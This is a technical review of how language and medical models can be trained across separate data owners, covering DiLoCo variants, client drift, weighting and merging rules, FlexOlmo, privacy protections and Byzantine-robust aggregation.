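Low cosines are common even when the data are alike. Khaled and colleagues measured them while training 150-million-parameter models with workers that all drew from the same distribution. With momentum-based outer optimisers, the average cosine over the middle half of training was about 0.3 for two workers and about 0.1 for 16. The lower cosines with eight C4 clusters than with four are therefore weak evidence that the clusters became more distinct. The lower cosines with clustered than with random shards are better evidence that the clusters differ, because both cases had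 the same number of workers.

Late in training, as the learning rate fell towards zero, the cosines rose with random shards, while with clustered shards only the spread of the cosines increased. Douillard and colleagues suggest that each worker was settling into a different nearby low point of the loss, and that averaging these points may have helped the final model.

### Average drift at the optimum

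The heterogeneity bound ζ² is the same whether or not the workers' differences cancel in the average. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, argue that this makes it far too pessimistic. Their alternative is the average drift at the optimum. Start every worker at the joint minimum x*, let it take H exact gradient steps, and call the result x_i. The drift is

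‖(1/n) Σ (x* − x_i)‖ / (ηH)

In the two-worker example, the learning rate is 0.1 and each worker takes ten local steps, so ηH is 1 and the drift equals the size of the pseudo-gradient at the optimum. That size is only 0.246, although each worker's gradient there has size 1.5. If the workers had equal curvatures, the drift would be zero.

Wang and colleagues also give an example in which the drift vanishes with many workers. Every worker's data follow the same linear rule from inputs to answers, plus random error, but the workers have different inputs. The errors shift each worker's private minimum in a random direction unrelated to the curvature of its loss, so the shifts cancel across a large population. However much the workers' gradients differ, plain averaging reaches the joint minimum as the number of workers grows without limit, and with a suitable learning rate, more local steps get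 it there faster.

With M workers and m examples each, the gradients differ by an amount of order 1/√m, while the drift is of order 1/√(mM). Leaving out constants, the drift is about 585 times smaller than the gradient differences for Stack Overflow's 342,477 users, but only about three times smaller for eight institutions. Institutions have much more data each, so both quantities are small if they really do share one rule, and the outcome for them depends almost entirely on whether they do.

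When text is split by source, the best prediction for a given input is nearly the same on every worker. After a few sentences of a recipe, the likely next word is much the same whichever worker holds the recipe. Splitting images by label can change the best prediction, because for a worker with only cats, "cat" is the right answer even for a picture too blurred to recognise.

Wang and colleagues measured the drift near the optimum, which they approximated by training models with ordinary minibatch SGD. They used handwritten characters split by writer and next-word prediction on Stack Overflow posts split by user. On both, the drift stayed near zero as the number of local steps grew, while the average size of the individual workers' deviations slowly increased. They also took measurements during federated training on the handwritten characters. After 50 and 100 rounds, the quantity that the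 usual proofs rely on was about ten times larger than the actual bias of the average. Images split by source can therefore be nearly harmless too, which suggests that the kind of split matters more than whether the data are text or images.

The supporting theorem covers only SGD on strongly convex losses, and its error bound contains the square of the drift, so it guarantees good results only where the drift is small. With AdamW, which DiLoCo's workers use, the workers' steps can nearly cancel far from the joint minimum, as in the two-worker example, so a small average movement doesn't show that the model is at that minimum.

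Drift does not seem to be near zero in every experiment on text. When Piaseczny and colleagues gave each worker a different source, drift probably explained part of SCAFFOLD's gain. Their sources included code and encyclopaedia articles, which may differ from each other more than clusters of web pages do.

### Where text would stop being safe

Hospital records could violate the assumption of a shared rule. One hospital might use "MS" for multiple sclerosis and another for mitral stenosis, or two hospitals might assign different billing codes to the same note. The correct next word then depends on which hospital wrote the record. Starting each document with a tag that names its source would restore a shared rule, because the model could learn each hospital's conventions.

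Company code has a similar problem when two firms use the same name for different internal functions. Both firms' code still follows the grammar of the programming language, which a model pretrained on public code has already learned. Such a model helps less with a proprietary file format, because its training text contained no examples of it.

DiLoCo weights workers by number of examples, so if an owner of text in a low-resource language has 2% of the examples, the average would include only 2% of that owner's update. Outer momentum with DiLoCo's settings multiplies an update that stays the same from round to round by up to 7, which would raise this to at most 14%. The other workers may also partly undo the update, because their training lowers the probability of tokens that never appear in their text.

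Contradictory answers to the same prompt are the hardest case. Suppose two owners have equal amounts of data, and one always answers a question "yes" while the other always answers "no". The best shared model gives each answer a probability of one half, with a loss of 0.69 for each owner. A model trained on either owner's data alone could get close to zero. The workers' movements from the shared optimum cancel, so the drift is zero and averaging finds the correct optimum. Momentum, control variates and pooling the data can't improve on that result. Wang and colleagues suggest personalised models when the drift is large, and this example suggests owners may need them even when the drift is zero.

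### What to measure before a run

Lei and colleagues measured the distance between the workers' private minima, which tracked accuracy closely in some tasks. On GLUE, the correlation between distance and accuracy across five values of α was −0.997. But on CIFAR-100, the distance rose from 0.97 to 1.10 between α = 0.1 and α = 10, while accuracy improved. Measuring the distance also requires training every worker until its own loss stops falling.

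A test of the pseudo-gradients would be cheaper, since it needs only one round:

1. Every owner starts from the same pretrained model and runs one round of local steps twice, on two random halves of its own data.
2. For each layer, the owners compute the cosine between each owner's two updates, and between the updates of different owners.
3. Each owner tests the other owners' updates on its own held-out text, and records whether its loss rises.

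The first cosine shows how much of the disagreement is noise. If two halves of one hospital's records give a cosine of 0.15, a cosine of 0.12 between hospitals is no cause for concern, but −0.2 between hospitals in the output layer would be. The third step can detect contradictory answers, which could easily be hidden in a single cosine over the whole model.

The owners should look at each pair of domains separately, because the average over all workers, which Douillard and colleagues report, can hide one unusual worker. If seven of eight workers have cosines of 0.2 with one another and the eighth has a cosine of 0 with each of them, the average over all pairs is still 0.15. One test at the start may not be enough, because the cosines in Douillard and colleagues' clustered runs became more variable towards the end of training.

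## Has a large model been trained this way across separate data owners?

Apparently, no large model has been trained this way across separate data owners. Developers have used infrequent averaging to train language models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the workers in those runs drew on a common body of text. Hospitals and drug companies have trained models together while keeping their data separate, but those models were much smaller and did not generate text.

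### Early runs and the cost of more workers

Prime Intellect, a company that organises training over the internet, released OpenDiLoCo, an open-source version of DiLoCo, in 2024 and used it to train models with up to 1.1 billion parameters. It then trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens of public text. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the run, in which up to 14 workers took part, each with eight processors. A worker took 100 local steps in about 38 minutes, and synchronising took another 8.3 minutes, so the processors spent about 82% of the time computing. The participants contributed processors but no text of their own.

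INTELLECT-1 answered 32.7% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model that Meta trained in one place on twice as many tokens, scored 41.7%. The two models learned from different text, so the gap does not measure how much infrequent averaging lowered INTELLECT-1's score.

That drawback is easier to see when one team trains the same model both ways. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Google researchers trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on C4. They used outer momentum of 0.9, averaged the models every 30 steps, and tuned the learning rates and batch size for each setting. The table shows the difference in loss between DiLoCo and data-parallel training, which synchronises at every step.

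| Parameters | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of workers and shrinks as the model gets larger. The researchers predicted from these trends that training with two workers would beat data-parallel training above a few billion parameters. Runs with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters were consistent with the prediction and used less than a hundredth as much communication as data-parallel training.

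According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, going from one worker to eight degrades the model about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computation as one. A consortium of ten institutions would need little of this extra computation, but the estimate comes from runs whose workers all had similar text.

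### Decoupled DiLoCo

In ordinary DiLoCo, all workers wait for the slowest one at every averaging, and one broken cluster can stop the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this wait. Douillard (2026) announced the method for Google DeepMind in April as a way to train across distant data centres with less bandwidth and more tolerance of hardware failures.

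1. The developers divide the model into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. Each worker trains without pause on its own shard of the data, and reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. At every step, a central program called the synchroniser handles one fragment, so each fragment has its turn every 24 steps. The synchroniser waits until a minimum number of workers, the quorum, has reported. It then allows a short grace period for others to join.
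3. It fetches the fragment from the workers that reported and merges their changes into one pseudo-gradient.
4. It applies Nesterov momentum and sends the new fragment to all workers, which overwrite their own copies when it arrives.

The synchroniser runs on ordinary CPUs, which fail less often than the processors used for training. A worker that breaks down is left out of the merge until it returns.

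In most experiments the quorum was a single worker, which makes the grace period important. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model with eight workers whose processors ran at different speeds. When the synchroniser waited for all eight, the model averaged 54.4% on seven text benchmarks. With a quorum of one and no grace period, the average fell to 51.4%, because the synchroniser often merged the work of only one worker at a time. Adding a grace period of up to one step raised the average to 55.3% and kept every processor busy.

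#### How the synchroniser weights and merges updates

A worker's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by the number of tokens per step. Suppose worker A takes 24 steps of a million tokens each, and worker B takes 12 such steps. Worker C has lost half its processors and takes 24 steps of half a million tokens each. B and C have each processed 12 million tokens, but the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 4:2:1. C has a lower weight than B because it spread the same number of tokens over more steps, each of them noisier.

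When all workers have similar text, these weights affect only the noise in the merged update. If each worker held a different owner's text, the weights would also affect what the model learns. An owner whose cluster handled half as many tokens per step as each of the others would have a quarter as much influence as each of them.

The merging rule is called radial-directional averaging. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the workers' updates were almost at right angles to one another. The average of such updates gets shorter as workers are added, so the operator would have to retune the outer step size whenever the number of workers changed. To avoid this, the synchroniser averages the updates' lengths and directions separately, then gives the merged update the average length and direction. If all the updates have the same length, the merged update has that length too, however many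 workers there are.

The updates to the token embeddings were often not at right angles to one another, so the synchroniser simply averages those. With 16 workers and a 2-billion-parameter model, this combination scored 54.5% on the text benchmarks, compared with 52.7% for plain averaging throughout. With eight workers, the gain was only 0.3 points.

The rule could be risky with separate owners because it lengthens the merged update more when the workers disagree more. For example, two updates of equal length with a cosine similarity of −0.9 nearly cancel, and the rule makes what remains about 4.5 times longer. FedExP also takes larger steps when workers disagree, and it did badly when Piaseczny and colleagues gave each worker a different source of text.

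#### Results on one company's data

In one run, eight workers trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8% on the text benchmarks and 58.8% on the image benchmarks, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for data-parallel training. Models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, trained on 26 to 141 billion tokens, also matched data-parallel training. After light fine-tuning, the 5-billion-parameter models differed more. The DiLoCo model scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU (18.6% against 21.4%), but higher on school maths problems (35.4% against 23.8%).

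The advantage is reliability. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million processors that each fail about once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. Data-parallel training, even when it could continue on the remaining processors, did useful work for 58% of its allocated time, compared with 88% for eight decoupled workers, with little change in scores.

A larger test is known only secondhand. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for ordinary training.

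In the paper's experiments, each worker loaded a shard of a single mixture of text and images, all of which Google controlled. The developers split the mixture to keep the workers busy and could have split it differently.

### Covenant-72B: separate participants, shared text

The largest run by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin and colleagues trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight suitable processors could join through a blockchain that paid contributors. At least 70 participants joined during the run, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each round.

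The workers used SparseLoCo with 30 local steps of AdamW per round. In each block of 4,096 numbers, a worker sent only the 64 largest. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 it would need at 32 bits per number. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication.

The table compares the result with INTELLECT-1 and with models trained in single data centres. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions.

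| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% | 44.8% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% | 56.8% |
| K2 Diamond | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% | 53.8% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% | 57.4% |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two large models from data centres, although it was trained on fewer tokens. Those two models were old by 2026, and the text and training recipes differ, so the table can't show whether infrequent averaging hurt performance. It does show that the method still works at 72 billion parameters.

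This run gives little evidence about momentum, because the shared model's update had none. The server-side rule was plain averaging with an outer step size of 1, which Lidin and colleagues lowered to 0.65 late in training when the loss stopped improving. This fits Khaled and colleagues' theory, which recommends a smaller outer step once noise dominates. Only the unsent entries that SparseLoCo carries over from round to round, here with a decay factor of 0.95, resembled momentum.

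The participants were separate organisations and individuals, but they didn't bring their own data. The organisers prepared about 1.09 trillion tokens of public web pages and a smaller set of higher-quality text, and assigned each worker shards to download. The system for detecting cheating depends on this arrangement. A validator measures how much a worker's update lowers the loss on the worker's assigned text and on other text. If the update lowers the loss more on the other text, the worker receives a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's update. This check requires samples of every worker's text, which a hospital couldn't provide.

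Another large internet run, Psyche Consilience, trained a 40-billion-parameter model on public web text and code. Its workers communicated at every step, so it did not test local steps.

### Projects whose data stayed apart

Medical institutions have trained models together while each kept its own data. Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, trained a model at 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen a patient would need, using chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results. Its average area under the curve across the sites, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 16% higher than that of models trained at single sites. The part that read the X-rays was a 34-layer residual network, a design with about 22 million parameters, while Covenant-72B has more than 3,000 times as many.

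Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, trained a model across 71 sites to outline brain tumours, using scans of 6,314 patients. It was 33% better than a model trained on public scans at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target.

*MELLODDY* (2023), by Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues, describes how ten pharmaceutical companies jointly trained a network to predict the effects of small molecules from their confidential test results. They shared the lower layers, and each company kept private output layers for its own tests. The private layers avoid the output-layer conflicts that do so much damage when image data are split by label. The joint models did better than those the companies trained alone, especially on tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug.

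None of these three projects could compare its result with training on all the data in one place, because the owners could not pool it. Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *Federated learning in medicine*, using brain scans that ten institutions had already contributed to a shared research collection. Federated training reached 99% of the quality of pooled training. This is encouraging for hospitals, but the study only covered image models trained for one well-defined task.

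No frontier laboratory appears to have announced a language model trained jointly with another company on text that each kept private. *FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limited use of federated learning for language models to the overhead of synchronised training and to lower performance. It proposes a method in which data owners never need to synchronise.

### FlexOlmo: separate experts joined by a router

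FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of an ordinary transformer, every token passes through an attention part, which looks at the other tokens, and then a feedforward network, which processes the token by itself. A mixture-of-experts model has several feedforward networks in each layer, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Developers usually train the experts and the router together on pooled data. Shi and colleagues instead had each expert train on one owner's data:

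1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text. Every owner receives a copy.
2. The owner adds a second feedforward network to each layer, starting as a copy of the public one. Only this copy and its router entry change during training. The attention parts and the public expert stay frozen.
3. The owner trains on 50 billion tokens of its own data and returns the new expert.
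4. The developer puts all the experts into one model and stacks their router entries, with no joint training.

Each expert i has a router entry, which is a list of numbers r_i. For a token with internal representation x, the router scores each expert by the product r_i·x, picks the experts with the highest scores (four, in the final model) and adds their outputs in proportions set by the scores. The owner initialises its expert's entry by running a sample of its documents through an existing text-embedding model and averaging the results, so a maths expert starts with an entry that represents maths documents.

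Each expert learns to work with the frozen public expert, which lets the experts work with one another. When the experts trained without the public expert, the merged model's average benchmark score fell from 46.7 to 38.8. An expert competes only with the public one during training, but with all the others after merging. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a small constant from the router's scores for the owners' experts. A developer can also tune the router afterwards on public text chosen to resemble the private data, which raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8.

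### What FlexOlmo gained, and against what

The first comparison used public text and three closed sets: maths, code and educational text. The scores are averages over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Public model after further training on maths only | 42.5 |
| Plain average of the separately trained models | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, which averages the models' predictions | 43.4 |
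| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Mixture of experts on pooled data, same training computation | 46.3 |
| Mixture of experts on pooled data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

The plain average resembles a single round of federated averaging with very many local steps. It beat the public model, but a model trained further only on maths did better. Shi and colleagues did not test repeated averaging, so the table can't show whether FlexOlmo beats DiLoCo on such data. Pooled training on all the data still did best, but it used twice the computation.

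Shi and colleagues report that FlexOlmo improved on the public model by an average of 41% and on Branch-Train-Merge, the best merging method, by 10.1%. The 10.1% figure can be calculated from the average scores, but the 41% figure cannot. The average score rises by 30% in the table above and by 24% (from 42.4 to 52.4) in the full test, which used seven closed sets and 31 tasks. A few tasks account for much of the gain. From the public model to FlexOlmo, the score rose from 8.1 to 50.7 on maths and from 1.0 to 17.3 on code, but only from 68.4 to 71.0 on general multiple-choice questions.

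The closed sets were also stand-ins, all assembled by Shi and colleagues from news articles, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts as well as the three sets above. The test is still harder than splitting one web corpus at random, because each expert saw only one kind of text. Without the router, such narrow training seriously hurt performance outside the training domain. A model trained further only on code averaged 27.5, well below the public model it started from.

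FlexOlmo's most distinctive property is that an owner can leave. The developer deletes that owner's expert and router entry, and none of the remaining experts has trained on the owner's data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. Federated averaging has no comparable part to delete, because every owner's data influence every parameter. Removal from FlexOlmo is most complete without the optional router tuning, which adjusts all the router entries together on samples chosen to resemble each owner's data.

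The main drawback is the extra computation and storage needed to run the model. With eight experts it has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token, almost three times as many as in the 7-billion-parameter public model. Each further owner adds about 4 billion parameters to store. Training is easier to organise, since each owner trains once, at a time of its choosing, on a twentieth as many tokens as the public model needed. But the experts do not learn from one another during training, and the shared attention parts are not trained on any private data.

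### Merging rules inside DiLoCo

FlexOlmo's competitors merge models once, after training. DiLoCo does something similar every round, so a better merging rule might also improve its averaging step. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* tested five merging rules in place of the plain average, on a 178-million-parameter model trained with eight workers, 30 local steps per round and no outer momentum.

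| Rule for combining the updates | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.990 |
| TIES: drops small entries, then averages those whose sign matches the majority | 2.997 |
| DARE: drops entries at random and enlarges the rest | 2.993 |
| TSV-M: reduces the overlap between the workers' main directions | 3.160 |
| Iso-C: gives every direction of the combined update equal strength | 2.929 |
| Iso-CTS: Iso-C, plus directions specific to each worker | 2.986 |
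| Data-parallel training, for comparison | 2.881 |

Only Iso-C helped much. The update to a weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns, or directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Usually a few are much stronger than the rest. Iso-C replaces all the strengths with their mean. Even without momentum, it beat DiLoCo with Nesterov momentum, which reached 2.950. IsoLoCo, which combines Iso-C with Nesterov momentum, reached 2.889.

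IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo grew with the number of workers, from 0.9% with one to 5.8% with 128. Because the rule helped even with a single worker, where there is nothing to merge, its benefit doesn't come only from reconciling differences between workers' updates. Most of the improvement came from weakening the strongest directions. Doing only that gave a loss of 2.894, compared with 2.931 from strengthening only the weak ones.

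Douillard, Rush and colleagues also tried TIES and Iso-C in Decoupled DiLoCo, but found both worse than plain averaging. They suggest that merging rules were mostly designed for models that had trained for a long time on different data, whereas their synchroniser merges part of the model at almost every step. The Montreal experiments used a much smaller model and updated the whole model at once, among other differences, any of which could explain the disagreement.

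The workers in both studies had shards of a common dataset, which may also explain why Iso-CTS did worse than Iso-C. Iso-CTS keeps directions specific to one worker, and these are mostly noise when all the workers have similar text. If one worker held the only medical records, the directions specific to it might contain what that owner had to contribute, and Iso-CTS could rank differently.

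## What must institutions settle besides convergence?

Convergence theorems assume that somebody has already chosen the objective, that every worker follows the protocol and, in most cases, that no worker leaves permanently. They do not cover what a worker's updates reveal about its data. Companies or hospitals that train a model together have to agree on these matters, and momentum affects most of them.

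### Whose data the model serves

With unequal weights, the objective becomes f(x) = Σ p_i f_i(x), where p_i is owner i's weight and the weights sum to 1. The theorems hold for any fixed weights, so they can't be used to choose the weights.

Take the two losses from the earlier examples, ½(x − 1)² for owner 1 and (3/2)(x + 1)² for owner 2. The joint minimum is at

x = (p₁ − 3p₂) / (p₁ + 3p₂).

Suppose owner 1 holds 90% of the tokens but needs four hours to compute an update, while owner 2 needs one hour. If the server applies each update as it arrives, the owners' speeds determine their weights. *FedRAW* (2026) models owner i's share of the updates as r_i/Σr_j, where r_i is one divided by owner i's time per update. Owner 1's share is then 20%.

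| Weights follow | Owner 1's weight | Owner 2's weight | Best x | Owner 1's loss | Owner 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 3.38 |
| Owners | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Arrival | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.85 | 1.70 | 0.04 |

Equal weights do not give the owners equal losses. At −0.5, owner 1's loss is three times owner 2's, because owner 2's loss is steeper and so has more influence on the result.

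Model averaging usually weights each institution by the size of its dataset. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) warns that this can under-represent smaller hospitals when dataset sizes vary a lot. In *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning* (2026), weighting by size was the same as weighting each owner equally because every worker had the same amount of data, which will rarely be true of real institutions.

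Few consortia would choose to weight workers by how many updates they send, but asynchronous training does so by default. In the HeLoCo experiments, for example, the fastest worker supplied 58% of the updates. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy called ACE. The server stores the latest gradient from every worker and, whenever a new one arrives, takes a step along the average of all of them. A slow worker's gradient is out of date but has the same weight as the others. The paper's convergence theorem needs no bound on heterogeneity, but it assumes a limit on how late a gradient can be.

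### Local steps that change the weights

Weights can also shift when owners take different numbers of local steps. If owner i takes H_i steps at a small learning rate, its pseudo-gradient is roughly H_i times its gradient. Plain averaging then gives it the weight

w_i = p_i H_i / Σ p_j H_j

instead of p_i. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, prove that federated averaging converges to the minimum for the weights w_i.

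The original recipe for federated averaging has this problem. Each worker makes a fixed number of passes over its data, so H_i is proportional to its dataset size. The server also weights each worker's model by dataset size, which therefore counts twice. If two workers hold 90% and 10% of the tokens, their effective weights are in the ratio 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the model settles near 0.93 instead of 0.5.

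The damage does not go away with more training. Wang and colleagues show that the squared gradient of the intended objective stays at a level of order χ²κ², where κ² is a heterogeneity bound similar to ζ² and

χ² = Σ (p_i − w_i)² / w_i

measures how far the actual weights are from the intended ones. They also construct a case that reaches this level, so the bound is tight. For the weights above, χ² is 0.64, and nearly all of it comes from the small owner.

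Their correction, FedNova, divides each pseudo-gradient by the number of steps behind it before averaging:

x ← x − H̄ Σ p_i Δ_i / H_i, with H̄ = Σ p_i H_i

If all owners take the same number of steps, FedNova reduces to plain averaging, so it does not correct ordinary client drift. With ten local steps each at a learning rate of 0.1, the averaged model of the two equally weighted owners still settles at −0.197.

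Wang and colleagues tested FedNova on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds, with classes split very unevenly among 16 workers (α = 0.1). With two passes over the data per round, workers took between 16 and 408 local steps.

| Local training | Plain averaging | FedNova |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, two passes | 60.7% | 66.3% |
| SGD with local momentum, two passes | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| SGD, two to five passes at random | 64.2% | 73.2% |
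| SGD with local momentum, two to five passes at random | 70.4% | 77.1% |

The server can feed the normalised average into server momentum without any other change. In the setting with random passes, server momentum reached 77.5% alone and 81.2% combined with local momentum.

Local momentum complicates the division because a worker's steps grow as its momentum buffer fills. If the buffer starts empty each round and β is 0.9, 10 steps add up to about 41 plain steps, and 100 steps to about 910. Dividing by the number of steps would give a worker that took 100 steps 2.2 times the weight it should have relative to one that took 10, so FedNova divides by 41 and 910 instead.

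AdamW is harder to correct because it rescales each owner's gradients separately. As described earlier, this biases the average even after a single step, so dividing by the number of steps can't remove the bias. *FedMIX-P* (2026) limits the differences in rescaling by starting every worker from a shared state each round and mixing the shared and local states at every step.

Owners might also take different numbers of steps on purpose. In Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos (2026), *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping*, each worker stops when the expected drop in its loss from another pass no longer justifies the extra drift, and the server averages as FedNova does. Mean accuracy was never more than one point below that of well-tuned federated averaging. Where the number of passes varied, accuracy rose by 4 to 8 points for the tenth of workers with the lowest accuracy. Randomly swapping pass counts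 among workers within a round made no detectable difference, so the gain seems to come from doing the right amount of work at each stage of training. A consortium that reports only mean accuracy would miss such a gain.

### What updates reveal

An update can reveal its training data almost exactly. If a layer computes Wa + b from an input a, then for a single example the gradient for b is a vector e, and the gradient for W is the outer product of e and a. Dividing a row of the gradient for W by the matching nonzero entry of e gives back a. Large batches and many local steps make this recovery less exact, but some information remains. In a language model, for example, the input embedding of a token receives a gradient only if the token appears in the text, so an owner's update shows which rare tokens its documents contain.

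Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server. Suppose three owners want to add up 5, 2 and −1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which the lower-numbered owner adds and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 40 for owners 1 and 2, −7 for owners 1 and 3, and 13 for owners 2 and 3, the server receives 38, −25 and −7. These add up to 6, the same as 5 + 2 − 1, but the server can't work out an owner's value from its message alone. Real protocols do this for every parameter, using integers that wrap around at a fixed limit, and include a way to remove the leftover random numbers if an owner drops out.

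Server momentum works unchanged under secure aggregation, since the server needs only the sum. FedNova also works, because each owner can divide its update before masking it. But secure aggregation doesn't protect owners from one another. In a consortium of two, for example, each can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop the finished model from memorising training data.

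Differential privacy limits both kinds of leak. It requires that adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance. The unit may be one record or all of an owner's data. To protect all of an owner's data, each owner shrinks its update to a length of at most C, and the server adds noise with standard deviation zC to every parameter of the sum.

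The noise then depends heavily on the number of participants. With z = 1 and a billion parameters, the noise in the average of ten owners' updates is about 3,200C long, while the average update is no longer than C. Fine-tuning only ten million added parameters reduces the noise to about 320C. If all 342,477 users in the Stack Overflow data took part in every round, the noise would be 0.09C for the billion-parameter model. Most of the noise points in directions that matter little, so these lengths overstate the harm, but protecting whole owners still looks impractical for a small consortium. Protecting single records is more realistic. Each worker limits the gradient of every record and adds noise during its local steps, where each record is one of thousands.

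#### Noise in the momentum buffer

If the noise is already in Δ when it reaches the server, momentum causes no further privacy loss, because the server computes the buffer only from protected numbers. Over a long run, momentum gives the same ratio of progress to noise as plain averaging. With β = 0.9, real updates and noise both stay in the buffer and eventually move the model by ten times their original size. Single steps look cleaner, though, because momentum enlarges steady updates more than random ones.

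The order of operations matters more for local momentum. If a worker keeps a buffer of raw gradients and adds noise only to the messages it sends, one record affects many messages, and the privacy calculation must cover all of them.

Shrinking updates also changes the objective. Suppose the two equally weighted owners take one local step per round and shrink their gradients to a length of at most 1. Anywhere between x = −0.67 and x = 0, both gradients reach that limit and point in opposite directions, so they cancel. The model can stop anywhere in that range instead of at −0.5.

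#### The cost in quality

There is little evidence on the downsides of this for language models. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (Sani, Iacob et al., 2024) presents secure aggregation and differential privacy as optional additions to federated training, and argues that access to more data makes memorisation less likely. That may be true on average, but it does not protect a particular patient's record, and private records are more sensitive than the web pages they would supplement.

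*Worldwide Federated Training of Language Models* groups owners into nested federations, for example to satisfy different jurisdictions. Under differential privacy, standard federated methods diverged, while the paper's system remained stable. This result is a reason for caution about plain averaging, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how much a given ε would raise perplexity.

Owners could avoid sharing parameters altogether. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) propose that each owner fine-tune its own model and answer a common set of public prompts. For each prompt, the server groups answers with similar meanings and returns a typical answer from the largest group, and every owner then trains on it. By their calculation, ten owners answering 1,024 prompts would exchange about 5 MB per round, compared with about 5 GB if they exchanged the parameters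 added to a 405-billion-parameter model. They show that the method is compatible with differential privacy for single records. However, the server treats isolated answers as outliers, so it could discard a specialist hospital's unusual but correct answer.

### Attackers and unusual owners

Byzantine workers send arbitrary messages, whether through faults or malice. A single one can move a plain average to any value. The usual defence is to replace the average with a rule that ignores extreme updates, such as the median of each parameter. But honest updates computed from different data can also be extreme, so the rule may ignore them too.

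Suppose nine hospitals each have the loss ½x², and a tenth hospital sends updates that fit ½(x − 10)². The right answer is the joint minimum, x = 1, if the tenth hospital is honest, and the other nine's minimum, x = 0, if it is an attacker. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer will be at least 0.5 from the right one in at least one of them.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, prove a general version. If a share δ of the workers may be hostile, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of δζ², or a loss gap below the order of δζ²/μ, where μ is the smallest curvature. More training or more gradients cannot lower these limits. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) gives a bound of the same form, with an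 extra factor for the quality of the aggregation rule.

Their experiments on handwritten digits show that the defences can do more harm than the attack. The first column of figures is for 20 honest workers with different data, imbalanced classes and no attacker. The other columns are for 25 workers, five of which were hostile and copied one honest worker.

| Rule for combining updates | No attackers | Copying attack | Copying attack, updates grouped in pairs |
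|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Median of each parameter | 80.4% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum (picks the update closest to the others) | 89.9% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Geometric median (smallest total distance to all updates) | 82.6% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

With the median, the model learned only the most common classes even when every worker was honest. The plain average resists the copying attack because copying only raises one honest worker's weight from 5% to 24%, but it has no protection against larger false updates.

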